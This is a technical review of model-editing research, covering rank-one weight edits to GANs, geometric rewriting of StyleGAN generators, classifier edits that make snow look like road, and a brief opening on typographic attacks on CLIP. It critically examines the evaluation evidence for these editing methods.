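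Two further ablations change how the update is found. Taking the direction from a single image instead of several marked regions lowered the score by about two points for spires and smiles and nine for trees. The extra context examples therefore mattered most for trees, the only edit limited to one direction. Optimizing the strengths Λ directly instead of projecting caused three to five times as much collateral difference. Perhaps direct optimization pushes further along the permitted direction and so applies a stronger edit everywhere. That would explain the higher scores for trees and smiles, but not the lower score for spires.

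### What LPIPS can miss

The claim that these edits leave other things unchanged rests almost entirely on LPIPS, which compares the features that a network computes at the same location in two images and averages the differences. *How to Evaluate Semantic Communications for Images with ViTScore Metric* (2023) points out that LPIPS therefore doesn't measure what the picture as a whole means. *Semantic Similarity Score for Measuring Visual Similarity at Semantic Level* (2024) attributes this weakness to convolutional layers, which process only a limited area at a time. If an edit removed the cross from a gable or a door from a facade, a viewer would notice at once, but the average would barely change because the edit covers few locations. A faint change of tint across the whole sky could affect the average more.

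LPIPS can also exaggerate the difference between two images. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) aims for a measure that stays steady when an image moves slightly, since people hardly notice such shifts. A rewritten generator that draws the same church a few pixels to the left might therefore get a worse LPIPS score than it deserves. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that perturbations invisible to people often reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a third. This is a weaker reason for doubt here, because those perturbations were constructed deliberately and the rewriting method doesn't search for changes that fool LPIPS.

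More worrying, I would say, is the averaging over images.

An average difference of 0.03 could come from a trivial difference in every picture, or from a difference of 0.6 in one picture out of twenty and none in the others.

Measuring the total area of each kind of object would catch some of what LPIPS misses. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) describes a method that adds up these areas over 10,000 generated images and compares the totals with those from 10,000 real ones. Bau (2021), in a doctoral thesis, checked the method's noise by comparing two random samples of 10,000 bedroom photographs, and found only small differences. Comparing the totals before and after a rewrite could show whether doors became rarer along with domes. The published results for the dome edits don't include this comparison.

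Object counts have gaps too, because the segmentation network can label only 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials. In *GAN Dissection*, people agreed on a name for what each of 201 units in a living-room generator responded to, but the network could not confidently label 47 of those units. One of the 47 responded to white stripes along the top and bottom of the image, a pattern that is not among the network's labels.

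### Human judgements of realism

Bau and colleagues also had people judge the realism of the spire and smile edits. For each comparison, they paired 500 images edited with their method with another method's versions of the same images. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which image in each pair looked more realistic, giving 1,000 judgements per comparison. The researchers left out the trees on towers because that edit was not meant to look realistic.

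Workers clearly preferred the constrained update to the baselines. They chose images from fine-tuning all weights in only 27.1% of spire comparisons and 8.7% of smile comparisons, and images from a freely trained layer in 38.1% and 6.8%. They chose the warped pixels in only 8.6% to 12.2% of comparisons. The smile classifier is a poor measure of realism. It counted 94.81% of the faces with copied mouths as smiling, but workers found the constrained update's version more realistic about nine times out of ten.

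However, workers preferred the unmodified church to the one with spires 63.8% of the time. With 1,000 judgements, chance would rarely move the figure more than a few points from 50%, so the edit made the images look somewhat less realistic. If some of the 500 images showed churches without domes, the two versions of those would have looked nearly alike and pulled the result towards 50%, and the preference for the unmodified version would be higher than 63.8% among domed churches.

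For smiles, the unmodified image won 50.9% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie, partly because most faces were already smiling and the edit changed little. The variant of the method that optimizes Λ directly won 53.7% of spire comparisons, despite causing more collateral change, but only 43.0% of smile comparisons.

### Watermarks

The church generator sometimes draws text resembling stock-photo watermarks, because its training photographs contained them. In 1,000 images from the unmodified model, Bau and colleagues counted 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom.

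They first zeroed units that they chose by marking the text in ten generated images. Zeroing 30 units removed all the watermarks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom, and zeroing 60 left 4. They then used the same ten images as context to compute the direction of the rank-one update. The target came from a single image in which zeroing 30 units had worked. After the update, they counted no watermarks in either position.

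The update thus outperformed the method that supplied its example. Bau and colleagues had expected it to only loosely approximate the effect of zeroing 30 units, since they allowed it one direction and zeroing 30 units removes 30. The feature vectors at watermarks probably share a direction that runs across many channels. Zeroing whole channels can only approximate that direction, and it also deletes whatever else the channels contribute, which would explain the distorted churches after 60 units. The example gave the optimizer a target for clean stone or grass in one place, and the direction determined where else to apply the change.

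Finding no watermarks in 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so a few may survive in a very large sample. Bau and colleagues do not report an LPIPS difference for this edit, and their statement that the main content changed little rests on example images.

Their slides and opening illustration also show edits being combined. The researchers removed the text, then added crowds in front of the buildings, then replaced the tower tops with trees, adding each weight change to the previous ones. The pictures show all three effects together, but there are no measurements of whether a later edit weakens an earlier one.

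### Hats, tails and glasses

In the replacements above, the new object usually goes where the training photographs had something similar. None of the generator's two million training photographs showed a horse in a hat, so putting hats on horses tests whether it can combine two things it has never combined. After the edit, the generator put hats on horses of various sizes, shapes and poses, in various settings.

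In other examples, the rest of the network adapted the new content to its surroundings. Lengthening one horse's tail also gave other horses longer tails, in colours and shapes that suited each animal. Removing one pair of earrings removed earrings of many types. A rank-ten edit removed trees in front of churches but left the model able to draw trees beside them, so the edit depended on the trees' position.

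Removing glasses worked only partly. With three directions, most of the glasses disappeared and the model restored most of the face behind them, but the side pieces of some glasses remained, as did the distortion caused by refraction through the lenses. The generator may draw the frame, side pieces and distorted skin from different feature vectors, so a direction chosen for one might not affect the others. A classifier that looked only for frames could count such a face as a complete success.

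Bau and colleagues chose all of these pictures for their high scores along the edited direction, so the pictures show that the edits can generalize to new images, but not how often they do.

### Windows and the light on tables

In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, turning on the units for windows makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops some distance away, and removing the windows removes the reflections. The generator has evidently learned an approximation of how light travels. Bau and colleagues set out to reverse this rule so that a window would darken the table.

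The researchers generated 15 kitchens, each once with the window units on and once with them off. A person marked the areas far from the windows where the light differed. The optimizer then trained a layer to reverse its output in those areas, making them dark with a window and bright without one. Every ten steps, a singular value decomposition reduced the accumulated weight change to rank one. This worked best in the sixth layer. In the edited model's pictures, reflections dim when windows are added and return when windows are removed.

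Reversing reflections is the strongest evidence in the paper that an edit can change a relation between objects and not only the objects themselves. A generator that drew every table darker would still draw tables brighter with a window than without. To make them darker with a window, the edit must change how the light on the table depends on something elsewhere in the picture. Turning domes into trees doesn't require this, because it only changes how one kind of place looks.

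It may seem surprising that one direction is enough, but the algebra allows it. Ignoring nonlinear steps, let k₁ be the feature vector at a spot on the table when there is a window and k₀ the vector at the same spot when there is none. The window's effect on the layer's output is W₀(k₁ − k₀). Choose a direction d with

d·k₁ = ½ and d·k₀ = −½

and set Λ = −2W₀(k₁ − k₀). The updated weights W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ then give

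W₁k₁ = W₀k₀ and W₁k₀ = W₀k₁

so the two outputs trade places exactly. The same update works in many kitchens if windows shift the feature vectors at their tables in similar ways. In the actual network, the edit might instead act near the window, on the signal that later layers carry to the table. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, Antonio Torralba, the senior researcher on the project, said the result suggests that learned associations can be "not only located but reversed". The pictures clearly show the reversal, but it is less certain that the researchers located the association. For the dome edits, they derived the direction C⁻¹k∗ from the memory theory in advance. Here the optimizer found a direction by fitting the 15 pairs, and the researchers picked the layer with the lowest error afterwards.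 The experiment shows that some rank-one change reverses the relation, but it did not test whether the theory could have predicted which one.

There is also no count of how many new kitchens follow the reversed rule, or measurement of what else changed in them. The demonstration added windows by forcing units on, so the results might differ in kitchens where the generator produces windows without that intervention.

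The researchers told MIT News that some rules appeared to be "edit-proof" and that some of their attempted changes had failed. They published no count of these failures, so the measured edits indicate how well successful edits work, but not how often a new edit will succeed.

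## Changing the shapes a generator draws

Copying a helmet onto a horse's head works because the generator already draws helmets. But a generator trained on photographs of cats doesn't draw ears with curled tips, so a user who wants them has nothing to copy. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022) presents a method for changing shapes in this way. It keeps the low-rank weight update but learns from warped pictures instead of copied features.

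Besides a missing source, another obstacle is that the rank-one update adds the same pattern wherever it applies. But to curl an ear, the network has to erase the old tip, draw fur where there was background, and add a new edge between the fur and the background. The change each location needs depends on its position relative to the rest of the ear.

### Learning from dragged points

The user looks through randomly generated images, rejects those in which the ear is hidden, and drags control points on the others. Each drag marks a point on the ear and the place where it should end up. A standard algorithm called moving least squares turns these few movements into a smooth deformation, Tᵢ for the i-th image. Training then looks for weights θ′ that minimize

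(1/N) · Σᵢ LPIPS(G(zᵢ; θ′), Tᵢ(G(zᵢ; θ)))

where θ stands for the original weights and N for the number of edited images, usually five to ten. LPIPS serves here as the training loss. It compares whole images, so it also penalizes changes outside the ear.

Wang and colleagues reached this objective after two failed attempts. They first tried few-shot GAN training, which uses the warped pictures as a new training set for a generator and a discriminator. Fewer than ten pictures were not enough, even with a pretrained generator, regularization and data augmentation. This training also doesn't use the pairing between each warped picture and its original. It only pushes the generator's images as a group towards the examples, so the generator can pick up the colours and textures of those few cats along with the shape of their ears.

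Next, the researchers searched the latent space for a code that would reproduce a warped picture without changing the weights. For a cat with drastically warped eyes, the search found only a cat with bigger eyes. Changing the latent code yields only images that the network can already produce, and the warped cat was not one of them. When the researchers trained the weights on the same picture, the generator reproduced it.

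### Keeping the shape and resampling the colours

The first models trained this way overfitted. They reproduced the examples, but on new latent codes they often drew blurry patches where the new shape should have been. Hundreds or thousands of edits might have fixed this, but making them would have required a lot of dragging.

The remedy, style-mixing augmentation, relies on a property of StyleGAN. The code that enters the early layers mostly determines shape and pose, while the code that enters the later layers determines colour and texture. One can therefore keep the original code zᵢ in the early layers and feed a new random code zₜ to the later ones. The result is a cat with the same outline and different fur, and the user's warp still fits it. The objective becomes

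(1/N) · Σᵢ average over zₜ of LPIPS(G(zᵢ, zₜ; θ′), Tᵢ(G(zᵢ, zₜ; θ)))

Each edit now supplies an unlimited number of training pairs, but these pairs add no new poses or head shapes. Generalizing to other poses and head shapes therefore still depends on the user's few examples and on what the generator has already learned about cats.

### One layer or all of them

The weights θ′ can be all the generator's weights or those of one layer. For the most compact version, Wang and colleagues write the new weights of one layer as

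W′ = W + UV

For an m×n matrix W, U is m×r and V is r×n, so the change has rank at most r. It has the same form as in the copy-and-paste method, with the rows of V as the directions, but here training also finds the directions.

Wang and colleagues tested these options on StyleGAN3 (the successor to StyleGAN2) generators for cats, horses and houses. They made four edits to the cats, including rabbit-like faces and cross-shaped noses, and two each to the horses and houses. For each edit, they warped ten images for training and five more for validation and testing. The table gives the LPIPS difference from the hand-warped version inside the edited region, without and then with style mixing, where lower values are better.

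| Weights trained | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40, 0.28 | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.36 |
| One layer | 0.39, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.31 | 0.41, 0.37 |
| One layer, rank 50 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.37 |

The tightest restriction on the weights gave the best result in every class without style mixing, but training all the weights was slightly better with it. This qualifies the lesson from the dome edits, where training all the weights did badly. Restricting the weights and varying the training pairs are both ways to prevent overfitting. With style mixing, the choice of which weights to train hardly affected the rest of the image, where the three versions differed by at most 0.01.

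Wang and colleagues still prefer the rank-50 version for most purposes because each edit takes up about 0.6 MB, compared with 4 MB for a full layer and 60 MB for all the weights. Training still takes 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the resolution, whereas a copy-and-paste edit takes seconds.

They also varied the rank, the layer and the number of examples:

- At ranks 1 and 5, the cats' ears did not change sharply. Results improved quickly with higher ranks and then levelled off, and for horses a full-rank update was slightly worse than a restricted one.
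- The second convolutional layer suited coarse changes, such as the rabbit-like faces, and the ninth suited changes to parts, such as ears and noses. This held for all three generators, but for elf ears and arched eyebrows on human faces they used layers in between.
- Beyond four examples, additional ones helped little. When they trained on different random sets of five, the scores varied only slightly for cats and somewhat more for horses and houses.

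### Comparison with other methods

Each cell in the next table gives the LPIPS difference inside the edited region, followed by the difference in the rest of the image. StyleGAN-NADA adapts a generator using CLIP embeddings, here those of the ten edited images. The CATs network finds matching points in two images, which can be used to transfer the user's warp to each new image without changing the generator.

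| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric rewriting, rank 50 | 0.30, 0.08 | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.37, 0.11 |
| Four few-shot GAN methods | 0.51–0.60, 0.53–0.67 | 0.45–0.49, 0.41–0.48 | 0.58–0.68, 0.54–0.68 |
| StyleGAN-NADA | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.25 | 0.64, 0.38 |
| Copy-and-paste rewriting, rank 50 | 0.53, 0.11 | 0.51, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.20 |
| Warp transfer with CATs | 0.24, 0.06 | 0.41, 0.07 | 0.47, 0.19 |

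The few-shot methods changed the surroundings about as much as the target. Style mixing improved most of them, but on cats their difference outside the edited region was still at least 0.42. The remaining gap supports the explanation that these methods do not link each original to its warped version.

Geometric rewriting has an advantage in this table because it was trained on LPIPS, the measure used for scoring. To assess the shapes directly, Wang and colleagues also measured how far the contours in each edited region lay from those in the hand-warped picture. The methods ranked in the same order, with CATs ahead on cats and geometric rewriting ahead of everything else on horses and houses. CATs has to align every new picture with all ten examples, and its transferred warps don't adapt when objects differ greatly in size. The evidence is still thin because the comparison covered eight edits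 with at most five test images each.

The copy-and-paste method hardly changed any shapes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a training objective designed for copying and pasting. I doubt this fully explains it, because in their comparison they trained the method to reproduce the warped pictures and used the context only to fix the directions of the update. Their own update at the same rank reached 0.35 on cats even without style mixing, against 0.53 for copy-and-paste rewriting. The fixed directions are therefore a likely cause, perhaps because directions that identify a kind of place well work poorly for moving an edge.

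### What the generator resists

When the ten examples warped only a cat's left ear, the edited model did not learn the change. Wang and colleagues then hid the right half of every image during training, and the new model warped both ears, though it had seen no examples of right ears. They infer that the cat generator is biased towards symmetry. The two ears may produce such similar keys that one layer cannot easily give them different values. Whether the change to the right ear counts as generalization or collateral change depends on whether the user wanted it.

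The method is weak at adding new objects. An attempt to turn windows into hourglasses changed only a few of the windows on new houses, possibly because windows vary so much in style and shape. A star sticker on cats' foreheads appeared in the right place but looked blurry.

Colour was easier to change than shape. Users painted over a region and marked what should stay the same, and training then adjusted the weights so that the output matched the paint. In a model edited to give cats red eyes, the pupils and the glints of light remained. Controls that other researchers had found in the original latent space, such as one for pose, also kept working in the warped models, which is some evidence that the edits left the generator's other rules intact.

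### Adding edits together

Users can combine edited models that started from the same generator by adding up their weight changes:

θ_new = θ + α₁(θ′₁ − θ) + α₂(θ′₂ − θ) + …

The numbers α₁, α₂, … set the strength of each edit. Wang and colleagues used an interface with one slider per edit to combine a model that changed the shape of cats' faces with one that changed their eyes, and got cats with both changes. They were surprised that such simple arithmetic worked.

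Part of the reason is visible in the algebra. If both edits alter the same layer, its response to a key k is

(W + α₁U₁V₁ + α₂U₂V₂)k = Wk + α₁U₁V₁k + α₂U₂V₂k

so each edit makes the same contribution there as it would alone. Later layers are nonlinear, however, and can mix the two. If the edits are in different layers, the earlier one also changes the feature vectors that reach the later one. I would expect trouble mainly when two edits move the same part in different ways. Wang and colleagues show pictures of successful combinations but don't measure them, and they report no failures.

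Researchers had already mixed the weights of related generators, and they use similar arithmetic on CLIP. *Resolution Dependent GAN Interpolation for Controllable Image Synthesis Between Domains* (2020) mixed two StyleGANs layer by layer, because coarse layers control features such as head pose and fine layers control lighting. Example images in *AIR* (2025) show smooth transitions between generators adapted to different styles.

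Nitzan, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Expansion of Image Generators*, found a limit to such mixing. They took pairs of generators that StyleGAN-NADA had adapted to two text prompts and moved gradually from one set of weights to the other, using CLIP to measure how well the images matched each prompt. Over ten pairs, the match to one prompt weakened about as fast as the match to the other grew. This is partly because each change has only half its strength halfway between the two sets of weights. The experiment did not test the sum that Wang and colleagues use, which can apply both changes at full strength.

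As an alternative, Nitzan and colleagues trained a single generator on all the new styles at once. They assigned each style to a latent direction that previously had no visible effect, and penalized changes to the original images. One face generator learned 105 additions this way, and combinations of two styles matched both prompts much better than mixed weights did. Because the styles must be trained together, users can't download separate edits and combine them.

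### Spreading unusual bicycle parts

The copy-and-paste method can still copy a rare shape that the generator already draws. *CreativeGAN* (Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari, 2021) used it to make unusual bicycle designs more common, and automated the choices that a user normally makes. Its StyleGAN2 generator was trained on 4,775 bicycles that people had drawn on a design website.

The program generates 1,000 bicycles and computes each one's features with an ImageNet classifier. It scores each bicycle by how far its features are from those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the training data, and keeps the 20 most unusual. A similar score for each pixel shows where a design is unusual, and a segmentation network identifies the part that overlaps most with that area, such as the frame. The program then copies the whole part and uses the same part on five random bicycles as the context. The update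 has rank 15.

In the published pictures, unusual frames adapted to bicycles with different saddles and handles. Rashad and colleagues measured novelty for seven edits. The feature-based score rose for all seven, and an image-based score rose for six. Neither score distinguishes a new design from a broken one, because a bicycle with a bent wheel is also unlike the training data. New frames often distorted the wheels slightly, and one extreme frame produced some bicycles with missing saddles. New handles left the rest of the bicycle nearly unchanged. Rashad and colleagues suggest that the generator represents handles separately but not frames and wheels. They did not test whether any of the designs would work as bicycles.

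### GAN editing in 2025 and 2026

Geometric rewriting seems to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still edit GANs, but often to change single pictures. *Generative Fields* (2025) adjusts StyleGAN2's style channels, while *WarpGAN* (2025) tunes a generator's weights to one photograph before editing that photograph.

Recent work also edits GANs to make them forget particular people. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) retrain a face generator so that the latent codes of up to 200 people produce other faces. They found that faces close to the forgotten ones in latent space deteriorated most, and they penalize changes to the weights that matter most for those nearby faces. In *LEGATO*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal by adding small modules and keeping the original weights frozen.

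Researchers have also edited the weights of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), a language model writes programs that edit the layers through which text enters Stable Diffusion. An edit should change the images for one subject, including in new scenes and styles, without changing those for other subjects.

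## Teaching an ImageNet classifier to treat snow as road from one example

Classifiers are in one way easier to test than generators, because you can count their right and wrong answers. Judging the dome and smile edits required segmentation networks, LPIPS and paid workers, and each measure left doubts. Elango's 2021 MIT thesis, *Rewriting the Rules of a Classifier*, proposed three uses for rewriting a classifier: extending its classes to variants it has never seen, weakening spurious associations, and adding new classes. Later that year, Santurkar and colleagues, including Elango, compared rewriting with fine-tuning on the first two uses.

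### Keys from the altered image, values from the original

The method starts from a pair of images, called an exemplar. In the snow experiment, the first image, x, is an ImageNet photograph of a police van on a road. To make the second image, x′, the researchers outlined the road by hand and filled the outline with a snow texture from Flickr.

The unedited network processes both images up to a chosen layer. At each location on the road, the features that enter the layer for the snowy image serve as a key k∗, and the features that the layer puts out for the original image serve as the value v∗. The optimizer then looks for the Λ that minimizes

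Σ over (i,j) in S of |v∗ᵢⱼ − f(k∗ᵢⱼ; W′)|, where W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

S is the set of road locations, and d is the top eigenvector of their keys. With several exemplars, S includes the marked locations in all of them. The function f is the whole layer, which applies a convolution, rescales each channel in a normalization step, and sets negative numbers to zero. Santurkar and colleagues computed the second-moment matrix C from the keys of all the standard test images.

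The classifier edit takes its key from the unfamiliar thing, snow, and its value from the familiar one, road. The layers after the edit already use road features correctly, so they don't need to change. In the generator edits, the roles were the other way around. To put trees on towers, Bau and colleagues took the key from a familiar place, a dome, and linked it to new content.

Such an edit might also help classes that supplied no exemplar. Take the wooden wheels from the first section, and suppose the exemplar is a car with wooden wheels in place of its ordinary ones. After the edit, a wooden wheel produces roughly the same features as an ordinary wheel. The network learned during training to use those features in its scores for both "car" and "scooter", so the score for a scooter with wooden wheels should recover too.

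The calculation's target is the network's own response to the unaltered photograph, so it does not use the label "police van". Fine-tuning on the same exemplar instead trains the network to classify the snowy image as "police van". As with the new photographs of cows, the label does not specify how the network should arrive at that classification.

The methods also differ greatly in how many free parameters they have. The last convolution of VGG16 has 512 input channels, 512 output channels and a 3×3 kernel. A rank-one edit there has 4,608 free parameters. Local fine-tuning, which trains all the weights of that layer, has about 2.4 million. Global fine-tuning also trains the later layers, for a total of about 126 million.

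### Why only some convolutions in a ResNet are suitable

A ResNet block outputs s + r, where s is the block's input, which a skip connection carries forward unchanged, and r is what the block's convolutions compute.

Suppose that one channel's output is the sum of s, from the skip connection, and r, from the block. On the ordinary road, s = 2 and r = 3, which gives 5. On the snowy road, s = 6 and r = 4, which gives 10. An edit inside the block that restored r to 3 would still leave a sum of 9, because the skip connection bypasses the edited weights and s still reflects the snow. Santurkar and colleagues warn that skip connections can weaken or cancel an edit in this way.

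They therefore edit only the last convolution before the addition and count the skip connection as part of the layer's output. The target in the example is then the full sum of 5, which the optimizer can reach by pushing r down to −1. This shift in r fits the exemplar exactly but may not fit other photographs, because it depends only on the key, while the skip connection may carry a stronger or weaker trace of snow.

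### Vehicles on real snow

To test with real photographs, Santurkar and colleagues chose seven ImageNet classes whose images often show roads: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and motor scooter. They searched Flickr for each name together with "on snow" and kept the pictures that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. They found about 20 photographs per class, except for traffic lights, which had only 9.

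The test is demanding because the edit has to carry over to other classes and to real snow. None of the seven classes is the police van, and the exemplar contains only pasted snow texture, whereas real snow has tyre tracks, shadows and slush.

Before the edit, VGG16 mislabelled some images because of the snow in them. It labelled a motor scooter "snowmobile", and a car wheel and a traffic light "snowplow". After the edit, it labelled all three correctly. Santurkar and colleagues report that, across the whole set, editing with the single exemplar consistently improved accuracy in several classes, while local and global fine-tuning on the same exemplar did not.

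There are so few photographs that classifying one differently changes accuracy by about 5 percentage points in most of the classes, and by 11 points for traffic lights. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

An edit that makes snow resemble road might also harm classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as "ski". To check this, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation network to find the 246 images with snow among ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The classifier's accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications. The researchers concluded that the edit did not disproportionately affect accuracy on these images.

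Three images are too few to settle the question. If all three were snowplows, accuracy on that class alone would have fallen by 6 points. The loss may also be small because skis and snowplows are distinctive enough for the classifier to recognize without the snow, or because the edit works mainly on snow that lies where a road would be and has little effect on a snowy mountainside. In the second case, the edit would be harmless to the classification of skiers partly because it affects less snow than its description suggests.

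### Repainting thousands of existing images

Collecting photographs by hand limits how many edits one can test. Santurkar and colleagues therefore built a much larger test by altering existing images automatically. Segmentation networks marked all instances of a concept, such as road, grass, sea or wheel. A style-transfer network, which redraws a picture in the style of a sample image, then repainted the marked regions. This could turn a road into gravel or snow without changing the car on it.

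The test used eight styles: black and white, floral, fall colours, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wooden. The researchers had three sample images of each style. They made the exemplars with one and held out the other two, so that they could test an edit for wooden wheels, for example, on kinds of wood the edit had not used.

They also kept a concept only if, in at least three classes, it appeared in at least 20% of the test images and altering it reduced accuracy on those images by at least 15%. They then removed by hand the cases in which the concept was the object to be recognized, because if style transfer has repainted a whole dog, even a well-edited classifier may be unable to tell whether it was a poodle or a terrier.

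The researchers tested VGG16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and VGG16 and ResNet-18 on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Each edit used 3 or 10 exemplars, all from one randomly chosen class. If every setting lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points, they left the classifier unedited.

### Counting the errors corrected

The score is the errors-corrected measure from the first section. If repainting causes 100 errors and 70 remain after the edit, the score is 30%. If the edit instead raises the number of errors to 120, the score is −20%.

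The share of errors corrected is larger than the gain in accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly, then misclassifies 150 of them after they are repainted. An edit that corrects 20% of those errors fixes a net 30 images, which raises accuracy on the repainted set from 85% to 88%.

The scale is also lopsided, since no edit can score above 100% but a method that turns 5 errors into 15 scores −200%. The published averages cover many concept-style pairs, so a few pairs with few initial errors could lower an average substantially. This mainly affects the negative averages for fine-tuning, which may exaggerate the harm it does in a typical case.

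### Results inside and outside the edited class

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected a good share of the errors on the class that supplied the exemplars, with the held-out textures as well as the one in the exemplars. The results on this class alone give little reason to prefer editing.

Santurkar and colleagues report that on the other classes, editing with three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, but fine-tuning usually added more errors than it removed. The benefit of editing extended to held-out textures. Giving fine-tuning more exemplars, or allowing a larger drop in overall accuracy, often made its performance on the other classes worse.

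One of their examples, in which grass turns to snow, gives more detail than such averages. The exemplars were photographs of English springer spaniels, and the classifier was VGG16. The table gives the share of test images whose classification each method changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Method | Corrected | Newly wrong | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 32.89% | 7.24% | 59.87% |
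| Fine-tuning | 3.12% | 11.25% | 85.63% |

Editing corrected the classifier's labels on more than four images for each one it made wrong, while fine-tuning made more than three wrong for each one it corrected. The published examples of corrections from editing include a croquet ball and a megalith, which have little in common with a spaniel except the grass in the pictures. Those from fine-tuning are a Scotch terrier and a miniature schnauzer. Among the new errors, the fine-tuned classifier labeled a croquet ball a maraca, and the edited one labeled a unicycle a mountain bike.

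The printed spaniel photographs suggest another reason for the difference. Snow misled the classifier on only one of the five. Fine-tuning learns from labeling errors, so it gains little from photographs the classifier already labels correctly. Editing compares features, which can differ between the grassy and snowy versions even when the classifier labels both correctly, so it can learn from all five.

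However, the edits corrected considerably fewer errors in other classes than in the class that supplied the exemplars, and they often left most of the errors in those other classes uncorrected. For ResNet-50, the published average shares of errors corrected in other classes with held-out textures are all below 20%. Santurkar and colleagues write that their approach lets a classifier recognize all vehicles with wooden wheels by treating those wheels as standard ones. An edit that fully achieved this would help other classes about as much as the class that supplied the exemplars, so the results fall short of a general rule.

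This may be partly because each key at VGG16's last convolution combines information from a wide area, a square 164 pixels across in a 224-pixel-wide image. A key taken from snow beside a police van therefore also reflects the van. The direction d may partly encode "snow near a van", and if so, an edit along it would act less strongly on snow near a traffic light.

The same style-transfer network produced the exemplars and the synthetic test images, including those with held-out textures. An edit could therefore score well on the synthetic test by undoing distortions that the network leaves in every image, without having much effect on real wood or gravel. The Flickr test rules this out for snow because it uses real photographs, but the other styles had no such test.

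### Constraining the whole image

Bau and colleagues matched features only where the new object would go. Santurkar and colleagues first did the same, using a mask to limit S to the concept's region. They corrected more errors when they removed the mask, which required the edited layer to reproduce the original image's features everywhere. They also ran the snow experiment without the mask.

Although most of the added locations have nothing to do with snow, Santurkar and colleagues suggest that they act as a regularizer, which limits overfitting. Where the two images agree, as on the roof of the van, the key from the altered image is nearly the same as the original key, so the target value is close to the layer's existing output. An update that also changed the response to van roofs would raise the error that the optimizer is minimizing.

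C already discourages broad changes, but it averages over all the test images and contains no specific information about what surrounds the snow in the exemplar. The unmasked locations provide that information.

The comparison does not rule out other explanations. Because each key reflects a wide area of the image, snow on the road also changes the features on the body of the van. The masked version leaves this indirect effect uncorrected, while the whole-image version trains the layer to reverse it. Removing the mask may also change the direction of the update, since the formula computes d from the keys in S. To separate these effects, one could compute d from the road alone and match features across the whole image, or compute d from the whole image and match features only on the road.

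Three more comparisons help to explain the researchers' choice of settings:

- Editing worked better the deeper the layer was, both for the class that supplied the exemplars and for the others. Fine-tuning also helped the first group more in deeper layers, with the second-to-last layer best, but its effect on the other classes got worse.
- More exemplars generally helped editing on all classes. They helped fine-tuning only on the class they came from.
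- Removing the rank-one restriction made editing significantly less effective on all classes.

Depth affects edits differently in classifiers than in generators, where Bau and colleagues found that the middle layers suited object edits best. The two networks run in opposite directions, so a generator's last layers deal with edges and colours, whereas a classifier's last convolutions have features for objects and surfaces such as road.

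### How much data "one example" involves

The optimization for the snow edit used only one exemplar, but the optimizer's settings were chosen using a much larger set of labelled images.

In the synthetic study, the researchers set aside 30% of the repainted images for validation and used the other 70% for the final scores. The validation images included classes that had supplied no exemplar. For each concept and style, the researchers kept the settings that corrected the most validation errors. For VGG16, they chose from 20 combinations, made up of four layers and five pairs of step size and number of steps.

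This selection favours settings that carry over to other classes. It also requires labels for those classes to count the errors, although the edits themselves used no labels. A user with only one altered photograph could not repeat the selection, so the published averages are probably somewhat better than that user should expect. The results on the held-out textures are cleaner evidence because those textures were not used in the selection.

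The comparison between the methods remains fair because Santurkar and colleagues chose the settings for fine-tuning in the same way. This process could also have found fine-tuning settings that helped other classes, but it usually did not.

The researchers chose the settings for the snow experiment from their synthetic results, because they had too few Flickr photographs to spare any for tuning. They picked settings that had worked consistently: the last convolution, 20,000 steps with a step size of 0.0001, and no mask. The synthetic study used the same VGG16 and included road as a concept and snow as a style, so they may already have seen how these settings performed on artificial snowy roads.

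This is less of a problem for two reasons. Santurkar and colleagues report that tuning directly on the Flickr photographs would have given quite similar results. They also used the same number of steps and step size, again in the last layer and without a mask, for their edit that stops CLIP from reading the word "iPod" as an iPod, so the same settings worked for two networks and two kinds of problem. Someone making a new edit might reasonably copy these settings, and would then need only one exemplar and a little over a minute of computing time. But without labelled images, they couldn't tell whether the edit had worked.

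The method is most attractive in specialist fields where few labelled images are available. *Improving Data Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing* (Panigrahi, 2023) describes a project with about ten labelled images of fossils in rock. Each image took an expert two hours to annotate, and fine-tuning on them did not produce outlines good enough for 3D models. The researchers turned to model editing because it required no more labelled data.

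Elango listed less need for domain knowledge as one advantage of rewriting, because the edits follow logical rules that a person would use to classify images. Santurkar and colleagues, however, say that editing requires domain expertise. Most people know that a fire truck on snow is still a fire truck, but it may take a palaeontologist to judge which differences between two pieces of rock a network should ignore.

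Santurkar and colleagues published their code and data, so others can repeat the snow test. Kim and Do (2025) later took a different approach to editing classifiers with Class Vectors, which capture how fine-tuning shifts a network's internal representation of each class. Each vector is specific to one class, while the snow edit changes how the network responds to a surface that many classes share.

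## Typographic attacks on CLIP and the one-example "iPod" edit

Santurkar and colleagues also used their editing method against a typographic attack, in which written text makes a classifier mislabel an object. If someone attaches a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a teapot, a CLIP classifier will probably label the teapot an iPod. Anyone with a pen and paper can carry out this attack without access to the model.

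### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

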